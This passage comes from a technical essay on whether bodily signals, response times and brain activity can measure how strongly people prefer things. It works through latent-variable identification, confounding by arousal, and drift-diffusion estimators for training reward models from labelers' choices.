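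Passing the count also doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. Suppose the bodily signals had loadings of only 0.2 each. Their correlation would be 0.04, and the formula for the choice loading divides by it. With 100 songs, the standard error of that correlation is about 0.1, so its estimate could easily be 0.01, which implies an impossible loading of 1.4, or negative, which leaves no real-number solution for the loading. Cutting the standard error to 0.01 would take about 10,000 observations. Kenny (2011), in *Single Latent Variable Model*, advises checking that all three correlations are statistically significant and that their product is positive, and suggests that analysts who get a standardised loading above 1 might treat it as a sign that the model is wrong.

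For travel models that combine choices with latent states, Vij and Walker (2024), in *Hybrid choice models*, check the choice model as if the latent variables were observed, and separately check the latent variables with the rules for models like the one above. The virtual-reality study of travel stress had four indicators, enough to meet the required count. But three of them came from one sensor, so their errors may be correlated, and the formula assumes they are independent.

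### When arousal moves both signals

Suppose that arousal also affects the listener's skin conductance and heart rate. She may have had coffee, or the room may be noisy. Arousal has nothing to do with how much she values the song and doesn't affect her choices, but it makes the two signals rise and fall together. It has a loading of 0.5 on skin conductance and 0.4 on heart rate, which adds 0.20 to their covariance and brings it to 0.50. An analyst who ignores arousal now calculates

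$$\lambda_1^2=\frac{0.42\times0.35}{0.50}=0.294$$

and gets a loading of 0.54 for the choice index in place of 0.7.

| Indicator | True loading on preference | Estimated loading |
|---|---|---|
| Choice index | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Skin conductance | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Heart rate | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The model fits perfectly. The products of the estimated loadings are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.50, exactly the covariances in the data, and with three indicators there are no degrees of freedom left to test the fit. But the latent variable has shifted from the preference towards arousal, and the estimates make the choice index look like the worst of the three indicators when it is the best.

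The model also looks more accurate than before, because it implies a correlation of 0.85 between its estimate for each song and the latent variable, up from 0.81 without arousal. But the estimate's correlation with the listener's actual preference is only 0.73, and its correlation with her arousal is 0.46. The choice index alone has a correlation of 0.70 with her preference, so the two sensors add little accuracy and make the estimate look better than it is. An analyst who knew the true loadings and the shared error could combine the same three indicators to reach a correlation of 0.79 with her preference.

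A nuisance factor can also distort the estimates in the opposite direction. When people notice something unexpected, their heart rate tends to slow briefly while their skin conductance rises. If this lowered the covariance of the two signals by 0.15, the estimated loading of the choice index would be 0.99, and the analyst would conclude that choices are almost free of error.

According to a University of Toronto text on measurement error, assuming errors are uncorrelated when they are correlated can do as much harm as ignoring measurement error. The text recommends a design in which errors may be correlated within one measurement procedure but not between procedures. To apply this to preferences, researchers would treat all the sensors on one body as a single procedure and add other procedures.

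### What a fourth indicator can expose

Suppose the listener also rates each song on a scale, and the rating has a loading of 0.8 on her preference. If one latent variable explains all four indicators, the covariances must satisfy

$$\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}=\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}=\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$$

because each product equals $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$. Here $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance of indicators 1 and 2, and the rating is indicator 4.

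| Product of covariances | Without arousal | With arousal |
|---|---|---|
| (choice, skin) × (heart, rating) | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| (choice, heart) × (skin, rating) | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| (choice, rating) × (skin, heart) | 0.168 | 0.280 |

With arousal present, the products disagree, and the analyst knows that a single latent variable with independent errors cannot be right.

She does not yet know what is wrong, because the product that stands out contains both the covariance of the two signals and the covariance of the choice index and the rating. Arousal may link the signals, as it does in this example, or the listener may want to seem to have good taste, which would distort her choices and her ratings in the same way. The second explanation gives loadings of 0.54, 0.77, 0.65 and 0.62, with an extra 0.22 in the covariance of choice and rating, and it fits all the data exactly as well as the first.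 It is also plausible, since the Toronto text advises researchers always to expect correlated errors in self-reports.

The choices and ratings are the better guide to what the listener values if arousal links the bodily signals, but the sensors are the better guide if vanity links the choices and ratings. A developer who hopes to use bodily signals to correct what people say about themselves needs the vanity explanation to be true, and the covariances cannot show that it is.

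A third sensor would be a much worse fourth indicator than a rating. Suppose the analyst adds pupil size, with a loading of 0.4 on preference and 0.3 on arousal. The three products are then 0.134, 0.137 and 0.140, and telling them apart would take an enormous sample. If arousal affected the three sensors in exactly the same proportions as preference does, the products would be equal and the test would fail completely. A fourth indicator helps when its sources of error differ from those of the existing indicators, which is usually not true of another sensor on the same body.

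### Moving arousal on purpose

An experiment can expose the error even with three indicators. The listener pedals an exercise bike before a randomly chosen half of the songs, hard enough to raise her arousal by one standard deviation. Her skin conductance rises by 0.5 and her heart rate by 0.4, but the price she would pay for a song stays the same.

If the analyst's latent variable were the only cause of changes in all three indicators, anything that raised it would move them in proportion to their loadings. A rise of 0.5 in skin conductance would come with a rise of 0.35 in the choice index. No such rise occurred, so the signals must respond to something that does not affect choices.

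This conclusion assumes that the bike changes only the listener's arousal. Exercise might also make her want faster music, which would be a real change in some of her preferences, and it raises her heart rate directly, whatever her state of mind. A loud noise or a cup of coffee would have other side effects, so the conclusion would be safer if several ways of raising arousal all changed the signals without changing her choices.

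Correcting the problem is harder than detecting it, because the analyst needs to know how much arousal contributes to the signals in ordinary listening. Two further measurements of arousal would be enough here, provided their errors are independent and they don't respond to preference. Combining them with each bodily signal in turn would give arousal loadings of 0.5 and 0.4. Subtracting the product, 0.20, from the covariance of 0.50 restores the original 0.30, and the three-indicator formula then gives the right answer.

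Kenny gives a similar general rule that an indicator may respond to two latent variables as long as each variable has enough indicators that respond to it alone. He warns that if every indicator responds to two, the model is very difficult to estimate in practice, even when it is identified in theory. It is hard to think of a bodily measure of arousal that a beloved song would not change, especially since skin conductance is a standard measure of arousal.

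### Measurement equations of any shape

The calculations so far assume that each extra unit of preference adds the same amount to a signal. In practice, the responses of sensors and bodies may level off. But if the measurement equations can have any shape, the unit of the latent variable loses its meaning. An analyst could replace every $z$ with its cube, adjust each equation to compensate, and predict exactly the same data. The order of the songs would stay the same, but the analyst could not tell whether one difference in preference was twice another.

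The data can still determine the hidden preference without straight-line relationships if the analyst restricts something else. Allman and colleagues divide cases into a known number of classes, such as songs the listener loves, tolerates and dislikes. Within each class, each measurement can have a distribution of any shape. Three measurements are then enough to determine how common each class is and how each measurement behaves within it, whatever the number of classes. The measurements must be independent within each class, and for each measurement, no class's distribution may be a weighted sum of the others'. With only two measurements, infinitely many solutions fit the same data, even when there are only two classes.

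Yes-or-no measurements carry less information, so the analyst needs more of them. For $r$ classes, Allman and colleagues show that this number is sufficient:

$$2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil+1$$

The brackets mean rounding up, so the formula gives three measurements for two classes, five for three or four, and seven for five to eight. The results also cover mixed types of measurement. One yes-or-no choice and two signals that each have at least $r$ distinguishable levels are enough for $r$ classes, which is encouraging for anyone adding sensors to ordinary comparisons.

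These guarantees for discrete data are "generic", meaning they hold for all parameter values except a set with zero volume. One kind of exception would be a signal that has the same distribution for loved and tolerated songs. In practice, the parameters will seldom match an exception exactly, but they can come close, and the estimates would then be very imprecise.

A model can have fewer parameters than the data have independent probabilities, and the data may still not determine those parameters. Allman and colleagues discuss an example from the statistician Leo Goodman with three classes and four yes-or-no measurements. The model has 14 parameters and the data supply 15 independent probabilities, but the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameters give the same distribution.

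Arousal is a problem here too, because it breaks the independence of the signals within each class. Splitting each class by arousal, so that "loved while calm" and "loved while agitated" become separate classes, could restore independence, but the theorem would still not apply. The listener makes the same choices whether she is calm or agitated, so her choice has the same distribution in both classes.

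Even where the theorem applies, it leaves the classes unlabelled. Someone still has to decide which class is "loved", and the theorem doesn't determine how much more the listener values a loved song than a tolerated one.

*Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models* (Hu and Schennach, 2008) deals with a hidden quantity that varies continuously. The data consist of an outcome, an error-prone measurement of the hidden quantity, and an instrument, another variable related to that quantity. The error can depend on the true value. For example, people might be vaguer about the price of things they value highly.

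The mathematics separates the data into one distribution for each level of the hidden quantity, but doesn't show which distribution belongs to which level. Hu and Schennach match them by assuming that the error has a mean, median or mode of zero at every true value. If the median error is zero, the distribution of stated prices with a median of €3 must belong to the songs worth €3 to the listener.

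So at least one indicator has to be right on average at every level of preference, in whichever of these senses the analyst picks. This condition is demanding for preferences. If people typically say €4 for a song that is worth €3 to them, the method labels that song €4, and adding more sensors would not change the label. *Identification of Nonparametric Monotonic Regression Models with Continuous Nonclassical Measurement Errors* (Hu, Schennach and Shiu, 2021) does without a second measurement or an instrument, but it requires, among other things, that the outcome moves in only one direction as the hidden quantity rises.

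### What learned representations recover

Researchers who use neural networks to find latent variables face a harder version of the same problem, because a network's measurement equations can take almost any form. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, introduced CEBRA, a method designed to give consistent answers despite this flexibility. It compresses each moment of brain activity into a few numbers, called an embedding. During training, the network compares a moment with a similar one, such as when the animal was in nearly the same place, and with several unrelated ones. It learns to put similar moments close together and unrelated ones far apart.

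Schneider and colleagues define identifiability as recovery of the true parameters "up to a known indeterminacy". In their simulation, two latent variables controlled the firing of 100 neurons, and CEBRA reconstructed these variables better than three other methods did. But they compared the methods after fitting a linear regression from the embedding to the true values. The indeterminacy in this test is therefore a linear transformation, which can stretch, rotate and mix the latent variables.

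Suppose the two variables were preference and arousal. An embedding could pass this test perfectly even if one of its axes were preference plus arousal and the other preference minus arousal. Neither axis would be usable as a reward. A developer would need an outside measure of preference to find the direction that corresponds to it. If that measure is a rating, the result depends on the rating, just as a decoder does.

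The same caution applies to comparisons between animals. Schneider and colleagues trained CEBRA on recordings from rats running along a 1.6-metre track, and its embeddings agreed better across rats than those from the other methods. Training on several rats together improved the agreement further. But they measured agreement after fitting a linear model from one rat's embedding to another's, which removes any difference in scale, so two embeddings could agree perfectly even if one were twice the size of the other.

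This hardly matters for the rats, because a camera can record where each animal is, but there is no such check for preferences. CEBRA located the rats to within about 5 centimetres, compared with 12 for an earlier method.

Another way to give learned variables a meaning is to build known equations into the network. Vo's EEG model does this with the drift-diffusion equations. The latent variables in those equations are easier to interpret than the model's other latent variables, but only if the equations accurately describe how people decide.

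### Comparing strength between people

Suppose two listeners, Ana and Carl, each hear a favourite song and an average one. During the favourite, Ana's skin conductance is 0.5 units higher and her heart rate is 2 beats a minute higher. Carl's are 0.25 units and 1 beat a minute higher. Both choose the favourite 88 per cent of the time. Carl may care half as much about music as Ana does, or he may care as much but have a body that responds half as strongly.

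The rescaling argument from the start of this section now applies to each person separately. For any person $p$, the analyst can multiply all the utilities by a number $c_p$, multiply the noise in that person's choices by $c_p$, and divide all the loadings by $c_p$:

$$\frac{c_p\,(u_A-u_B)}{c_p\,s_p}=\frac{u_A-u_B}{s_p},\qquad \frac{\lambda_p}{c_p}\,c_p\,(u_A-u_B)=\lambda_p\,(u_A-u_B)$$

The choice probabilities and the signals stay the same. As long as loadings and noise can differ freely between people, no number of choices, sensors or listening sessions can determine whether Carl's preference is weaker than Ana's. The data can still show that Ana's preference for one song over another is twice as strong as her preference between two others, if her loadings stay constant.

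Comparing the strength of preferences between people requires measurement invariance, meaning that at least one indicator relates to preference in the same way for everyone. Researchers can only partly test this. If Carl's heart rate had risen by 2 beats instead of 1, the ratio of his two signals would differ from Ana's, so at least one loading would have to differ between them, but it would be unclear which. Carl's preference would be half as strong as Ana's if their skin-conductance loadings were the same, but equally strong if their heart-rate loadings were the same. Even when the ratios match, as in the original figures, all of Carl's loadings could be half the size of Ana's.

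Some researchers scale each person's skin conductance by their largest response, for instance to a sudden loud noise. This corrects for differences in sweat glands if the noise startles everyone equally, which is another assumption about how strongly different people feel. Using money to compare preferences has a similar weakness. Ana and Carl may both be willing to pay €3 for a song, but €3 means less to the richer of them.

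Comparing levels is harder still because it also requires equal baselines. Analysts often subtract each person's average reading to remove differences in resting physiology, but this also removes any evidence that one person enjoys everything more than another.

A reward model that pools data from many people needs a scale for each person's utilities, even if its developers never discuss the choice. Setting the variance of everyone's utilities to 1 gives Ana and Carl equal influence, even if one cares more. Assuming that everyone has the same skin-conductance loading gives Ana twice Carl's influence, even if their signals differ only because she sweats more easily.

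## Response time as a measure of preference strength

People tend to take longer over a choice when they value the options about equally. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, timed 42 students as they chose between pairs of films, musicians and other well-known items. The students took about two seconds to choose between the mathematicians Carl Gauss and Guillaume de l'Hôpital, and picked Gauss 89 per cent of the time. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and split 59 to 41 per cent.

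A developer who recorded how long a labeler took to make each comparison would have a second indicator of the labeler's preference, in addition to the choice itself. Several recent methods use these response times to train reward models. Most of these methods use the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, to describe how preference affects response time.

### From utility to choices and times

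In this model, a person choosing between A and B accumulates noisy evidence about which is better. After $t$ seconds the evidence is

$$W_t=vt+N_t$$

The drift $v$ is the utility difference between A and B, and $N_t$ is random noise whose variance grows by 1 every second. The person picks A when the evidence reaches a boundary $b$, and B when it reaches $-b$. A cautious person has a high boundary.

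The choice probability follows from a symmetry. Take any path of evidence that ends at $b$, and flip it so that it ends at $-b$. With a drift of $v$, the original path is $e^{2bv}$ times as likely as its mirror image, however long it takes. Every path to A has a mirror image that leads to B, so the odds of choosing A are also $e^{2bv}$, and

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a noise scale of $1/(2b)$. An analyst who ignores the times is left with the Bradley-Terry model.

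To get the mean time, note that the noise averages zero, so the average evidence at the moment of decision is $v$ times the mean response time. The evidence at that moment is either $b$ or $-b$, and its average is $b$ times the difference between the two choice probabilities, which equals $b\tanh(bv)$. Therefore

$$E[T]=\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

When the options are equally good, the mean time is $b^2$. The table gives both quantities for a boundary of 1.

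| Utility difference | Probability of choosing A | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When a preference is strong, choices carry little information about how strong it is. As the utility difference increases from 2 to 4, the probability of choosing the preferred option rises by less than two percentage points, while the mean response time falls by almost half.

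Response times also help distinguish between utility differences that produce the same choice rate. A utility difference of $v = 1$ with a boundary of $b = 1$ produces an 88 per cent choice rate, and so does $v = 2$ with $b = 0.5$. The mean response time is 0.76 seconds in the first case and 0.19 seconds in the second, so a few dozen timed answers would probably tell them apart. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean choice is $\tanh(bv)$, and dividing it by the mean time gives $v/b$. If a person's boundary is known, multiplying this ratio by $b$ gives their utility difference.

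### An intense minority

Most preference datasets pool the answers of many labelers, who want different things. Suppose that all labelers have a boundary of 1, and that 70 per cent mildly prefer A while 30 per cent strongly prefer B.

| | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility difference | 0.5 | −2 | −0.25 |
| Share choosing A | 73% | 1.8% | 51.7% |
| Mean choice | 0.46 | −0.96 | 0.034 |
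| Mean time (seconds) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The average labeler is better off with B, but 51.7 per cent of the answers favour A. A reward model trained on these choices would estimate a utility difference of about +0.03, and more data would not change its sign. The minority cannot express its stronger preference through choices because its members already pick B 98 per cent of the time.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the general result, from earlier work. With unlimited data from labelers whose preferences differ, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count, which is how often each one beats the others across the whole population. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility, as it does here.

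Other researchers have put a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If $\beta$ is twice the boundary, the best option can have at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

times the average utility of the one chosen from choice data. This is about 1.3 for a boundary of 1 and about 5 for a boundary of 5. The loss grows because more cautious labelers choose more consistently, and their choices then reveal less about how much they care.

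Response times add information to the choices. In the example, people who pick A take 0.92 seconds on average, and people who pick B take 0.65, because most of the B answers come from the minority. An analyst could see this difference in anonymous data without knowing who belongs to which group.

Dividing the whole population's mean choice by its mean response time does not solve the problem, however, because the result, 0.034 / 0.79 or about +0.04, still favours A. Each group's mean choice equals its utility difference times its mean time, so the ratio is an average of the two utility differences, weighted by the total time each group spends deciding. The majority accounts for 82 per cent of that time, so its mild preference gets too much weight.

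Two methods from 2025 estimate this ratio. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, fit a function $x$ of the two options by minimising the average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}tx^2-zx$$

where $z$ is the choice, coded 1 or −1, and $t$ is the time. The minimum lies at the mean choice divided by the mean time. They applied the method to one person at a time, which avoids the problem. After training on 100 of a person's decisions about money now or later, their model made the wrong prediction for 6 per cent of 40 further decisions, and it predicted better than a model trained on choices alone. The other method, from Sawarni and colleagues, assumes that all labelers share one reward function. With the mixed population, it would settle on +0.04.

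### Weighting each answer by its time

The estimator that Echenique, Fallah, Huang and Jordan published in May 2026 corrects each answer before pooling. It multiplies every choice by a weight $w_b(t)$ that depends on how long the labeler took, and then averages:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\,w_b(t_i)$$

They look for a weight that makes $z\,w_b(t)$ equal to the utility difference on average, for every possible utility difference. The symmetry argument above shows that, for a person with a given drift and boundary, the choice and the time are independent. The average of the product is therefore $\tanh(bv)$ times the average weight, and the average weight has to be $v/\tanh(bv)$. Only one smooth function achieves this:

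$$w_b(t)=\frac{\sum_{k\ge0}\left(\frac{c_k^2}{t}-1\right)e^{-c_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k\ge0}(-1)^k c_k\,e^{-c_k^2/2t}},\qquad c_k=(2k+1)b$$

For fast answers the first terms dominate and the weight is close to $b/t-1/b$. With a boundary of 1, the weights are as follows.

| Time (seconds) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9 | 3 | 1.01 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

In the mixed population, the majority's answers get an average weight of 1.08 and the minority's get 2.07. Multiplying these weights by each group's mean choice gives 0.5 and −2, and averaging over the population gives −0.25, which is the correct value. This requires only one answer from each labeler and no knowledge of which group they belong to. If the boundary is known, roughly 300 answers would put the estimate two standard errors below zero.

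Dividing each person's choice by their own response time and averaging the results is simpler, but it does not have this property. On average, it turns a utility difference of 0.5 into 0.89 and a difference of 2 into 2.93. These errors happen to nearly cancel in the example, but with an 80–20 split, where the true average is zero, the rule would give an average preference for A of 0.13.

The weight depends on the boundary, which the analyst must also estimate. Over a very short time the drift hardly moves the evidence, so a very fast answer requires a lucky run of noise. How rare such runs are depends mostly on how far away the boundary is. To measure their rarity, Echenique and colleagues take the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over all the answers, and call it $L(\lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is large, only the fastest answers contribute to it. As $\lambda$ grows,

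$$\frac{-\log L(\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

approaches $b$. With 10,000 answers they would set $\lambda$ to about 28. Leaving sampling error aside, the formula then gives 0.84 for the mixed population, whose true boundary is 1. Combining two values of $\lambda$ removes most of the error:

$$\tilde b=\frac{\log L(\lambda)-\log L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

In the example, this gives a boundary estimate of 0.99. Echenique and colleagues prove that the estimates of the boundary and the average utility difference converge on the true values as the number of labelers grows. But the estimates depend on the fastest answers, which are also the most likely to be accidents. If one answer in a hundred were a stray click after 0.05 seconds, the boundary estimate would fall to about 0.63.

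For a dataset with many different pairs, they describe each option by its features and assume utility is a weighted sum of those features, with different weights for each labeler. They then treat each weighted choice as a noisy measurement of a utility difference and use ordinary linear regression to find the population's average weights. Building the method into the training of a full reward model remains future work.

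### How well the estimator performed

On simulated data, the estimator performed as the theory predicts. In one test the utility differences varied uniformly between −0.25 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.25 and a boundary of 1.25. Echenique and colleagues gave the choice-only method the true boundary, while their response-time method had to estimate it. As samples grew to a million answers, the response-time method kept improving, but the error of the choice-only method stopped falling because its estimate converges on about 0.22, a modest bias. The same pattern appeared with four features and four different distributions of preferences, in samples of up to ten million. The drift-diffusion model generated the data in these simulations, so they could not show how the estimator performs when people decide in some other way.

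The real data came from an experiment by Dianna Amasino and colleagues in which people chose between $10 later and a smaller sum today. Echenique and colleagues pooled 13,793 choices by 98 people, ignored who made each one, and tried to recover the average weights on money and delay. They scored each method by the angle between its estimated weights and a target. With 5,000 choices, the response-time method was off by about 4 degrees and the choice-only method by about 6 or 7.

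Their target was the average of 98 Bradley-Terry models, each fitted only to one person's choices, about 140 of them. Comparing estimates with this target is a sensible way to check whether response times can make up for not knowing who made each choice, but it cannot show that response times measure anything that a person's own choices don't. The angle also ignores the overall size of the weights, which is the preference strength that response times should reveal. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to one person estimates utility multiplied by that person's boundary, which is larger for cautious people, so they count for more in the target.

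This suggests that developers who can identify their labelers could instead fit a separate reward model for each one. Doing so avoids the Borda problem without response-time data, provided each labeler answers enough questions and the labelers' boundaries are similar. The new estimator is most useful when the data are anonymous or each person answers only a few questions.

### Three other designs

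*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) addresses the case where only one person has compared a pair of outputs, so the mean response time for that pair is unknown. A model has to predict the mean time, and its errors carry over to the estimated reward. Suppose the true utility difference and the boundary are both 1, so the mean choice and the mean time are both 0.76. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives the correct difference of 1, but if the model predicts a mean time that is 10 per cent too high, the result is 0.91.

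To reduce this error, they first obtain a rough reward estimate $\tilde r$, for example from choices alone, and then find the reward $r$ that minimises the average of

$$\big(z-(T-\hat t\,)\,\tilde r-r\,\hat t\,\big)^2$$

where $T$ is the recorded time and $\hat t$ the predicted mean. The middle term corrects for the difference between the two. If the rough estimate is 0.9 and the predicted time is again 10 per cent too high, the result is 0.99. The two errors multiply, so a 10 per cent error in each leaves an error of about 1 per cent.

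They also prove that, for linear rewards, the error of choice-only training grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows much more slowly. This matches the first table, where choice probabilities level off near 100 per cent while response times keep falling. Their largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 comparisons of generated images. They simulated both the choices and the response times by taking utilities from an existing image-scoring model and feeding them into the drift-diffusion model. On this simulated data, their method had clearly lower error than choice-only training.

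*ResponseRank* relies on a weaker assumption because it needs only the order of the response times within a group of comparable answers, such as those from one labeler. Suppose a labeler answers three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. Training pushes the reward model to score the chosen output above the rejected one in all three, with the largest gap in the first comparison and the smallest in the third. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so a developer can mix timed and untimed data.

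In simulations where labelers worked at different speeds, *ResponseRank* needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data to match training on choices alone. Its advantage was smallest when a drift-diffusion model generated the response times, because those times were the noisiest. A rival method that used a fixed formula to convert times into preference strengths, ignoring differences in speed between labelers, did worse than training on choices alone.

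Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, want a reward model that adapts to a new kind of person without retraining. They use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones. For each comparison, they average the choices and response times of several annotators who share the same preferences, and give the network the ratio of the two averages. They must therefore already know which annotators share preferences. Pooling the majority and the minority from the earlier example would again give the wrong sign.

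In their simulations, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted 92.5 per cent of choices correctly for familiar kinds of people and 69.4 per cent for a new kind without response times. With response times, the figures were 90.5 and 87.5 per cent. The gain for new people was smaller in real data on 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks. After 16 examples from new people, accuracy was 70.5 per cent with response times and 63.1 per cent without.

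Sun and colleagues prove that adaptation from choices alone is impossible for a one-layer network that must decode every new person with the same linear formula. They describe this limit as fundamental, but under their own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on enough varied choices from the new person would recover that person's preferences. Response times make the task easier for the network, but they are not the only source of the information.

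### When a fast answer means something else

All these methods treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference, at least among similar comparisons. Caution, distraction, habit and difficulty also affect speed, and the estimator for anonymous data has the least protection against them.

Its main assumption is that everyone has the same boundary. Suppose half the labelers are hasty, with a boundary of 1 and a utility difference of −0.5, and the other half are cautious, with a boundary of 2 and a utility difference of 1. The average utility difference is 0.25, so A is better. Echenique and colleagues show that when boundaries differ, their boundary estimate converges on the lowest one, which is 1 here. With that boundary, the cautious half's slow answers count as signs of weak preference, and their estimated utility difference is only about 0.14. The overall estimate is −0.18, which favours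 B, whereas choices alone would have favoured A by 63 per cent to 37.

Echenique and colleagues suggest grouping labelers by something observable, such as the task or the labeling interface, and estimating a boundary for each group. This helps only if the people within a group are similarly cautious. *ResponseRank* avoids the problem by comparing each answer only with others from the same labeler, but this discards differences in speed between people that could reveal a minority with intense preferences. Using those differences would bring back the problem, discussed in the previous section, of comparing people.

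Distraction is probably the most common reason that boundaries differ. Wang and Zaman gave their polls to 164 unsupervised online workers as well as to the supervised students. All of them had passed basic attention checks and could name the items correctly.

| | Supervised students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response time (seconds) | 3.18 | 2.11 |
| How often people chose the less popular item | 21% | 30% |
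| Correlation between closeness of the choice and time | 0.74 | 0.35 |

The online workers were faster, but their answers were closer to random, which is what a lower boundary would produce, so their speed was a sign of less care. Both groups were slower over close choices, so response time still carried information about preference, but the relationship was much weaker among the online workers. Their working conditions were also more like those of people who label AI outputs from home.

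Wang and Zaman's model gives each person a separate engagement level and splits response time into the time needed to recognise the items and the time needed to decide. It fitted their data better than standard choice models did. But it needs many answers from each person, so it would not work for anonymous labelers who answer once.

A bias towards one option can also look like a strong preference. If the evidence starts closer to B's boundary, people who choose B will do so quickly even if they hardly care. A population with this bias could answer faster for B than for A, just as the intense minority would. Randomising the options' positions corrects for a habit of clicking on the right, but not for a first impression that favours the longer or more familiar answer.

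The basic model predicts that, for one person facing one pair of options, mistakes take as long as correct answers. In some experiments with hard tasks, mistakes are faster, and psychologists have added random starting points to the model to account for this. If people become less cautious as a decision drags on, mistakes will be slower. The weights rely on choice and response time being independent, which either pattern would contradict.

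Response times can also fail to reveal preference strength when questions differ in difficulty. Echenique and colleagues write that response times determine the scale of utility, but their model assumes that the noise in the evidence has the same variance for every person and every question. Suppose again that a labeler cares twice as much about medical advice as about jokes and finds it twice as hard to judge. For jokes, her utility difference, noise and boundary are all 1. For medical advice, all three are 2, with the higher boundary reflecting that she waits for more evidence when the evidence is less reliable. This doubles the height of both the boundary and every path of evidence, so each path reaches the boundary at the same moment as before. She makes the same choices in the same time for both kinds of question, so response times do not correct the error that a choice-only reward model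 makes about her.

### Long answers from language models

The standard evidence for the drift-diffusion model comes from simple decisions that take a few seconds, such as choosing a snack. A labeler comparing two answers from a language model may have to read several hundred words before choosing.

Even a short reading time distorts the boundary estimate. With $\lambda$ at 28, a constant reading time of 0.1 seconds adds about 1.1 to an estimate that should be 1. Echenique and colleagues give a version of their method that uses three values of $\lambda$ to estimate a constant delay and subtract it. They leave reading times that vary between labelers or texts to future work. Sawarni and colleagues treat the delay as known in their main analysis and note that for language it may depend on the text.

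Variation in reading time could easily be larger than the signal in decision time. Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Someone who reads 10 per cent more slowly takes an extra 15 seconds, which may be longer than the decision itself. Labelers also don't gather evidence at a steady rate when they read one answer to the end before starting the other, and they may decide halfway through the second.

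For language models, Echenique and colleagues suggest adding answer length to the features that determine the drift. But a feature in the drift makes one option more likely to be chosen, so it cannot represent how a long text slows the labeler down regardless of which answer she prefers.

| Method | Source of the response times | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Echenique and colleagues | 98 people choosing between sums of money | Closer to the target weights than choices alone |
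| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulation, using real generated images | Lower error than choices alone |
| Sun and colleagues | 42 people choosing between snacks | 70.5% accuracy for new people, against 63.1% |
| *ResponseRank* | 227 crowdworkers comparing language-model answers | Poor performance |

Only *ResponseRank* used real response times from people who labeled language-model outputs. Its data came from MultiPref, which has four crowdworker judgments of each comparison and records how long each judgment took. *ResponseRank* compared times only between judgments by the same labeler on answers of similar length, and repeated the training 30 times with different splits of the data. It concluded that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset.

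The failure may be due more to the dataset than to response time in general. MultiPref's labelers also rated the strength of their preference, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and gave reasons. The recorded time includes this extra work, so it is a poor measure of how long the choice took.

The same experiment tried two other measures of strength in place of response times. Using the labelers' own descriptions of a preference as slight or clear improved the reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 percentage points over choice-only training, which could easily be chance. Using the degree of agreement among the four labelers improved it by 3.0 points, and matched choice-only training with about 30 per cent fewer comparisons. Measuring agreement is more expensive than recording response times, since four people have to judge every pair. It also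 measures how evenly the labelers were split, so it would not reveal that a minority felt strongly.

A fairer test of response time would record when the labeler finished reading and when she chose, and ask for ratings and reasons only afterwards. It would also need several answers per labeler, to separate caution from strength of preference, and a measure of preference strength that doesn't come from the same choices. Logging times takes little effort, as Echenique and colleagues rightly say, but nobody has yet shown that response times from ordinary labeling improve a language model's reward model.

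## Brain activity as a measure of value

A brain scanner produces thousands of numbers every second or two, compared with one response time per choice. Some of these numbers come from regions whose activity rises with how much a person values what they see. If such a reading had a high and stable loading on preference, it could measure how strongly a person prefers something, which choices alone don't determine. Its relationship to preference appears to be real but weak. The best results come from averaging over many people, which is little help to a developer who wants to know what one person prefers.

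### The regions that track value

Neuroscientists most often look for signals of value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the front of the brain, and the ventral striatum, a deep structure that includes the nucleus accumbens. Bigne, Boksem and colleagues (2025), in *How to Conduct Valuable Marketing Research With Neurophysiological Tools*, describe two early fMRI experiments from 2007. In one, products that people liked activated the accumbens, while excessive prices activated the insula. In the other, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, tracked how much people would pay for snacks.

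Some researchers think these regions encode the value of everything in a common currency, which lets people choose between things as different as a meal and a concert. If so, the brain signal in a joint model would have the same loading for every kind of item. The signal could then show that the earlier labeler cares twice as much about medical advice as about jokes, which her choices and response times did not reveal.

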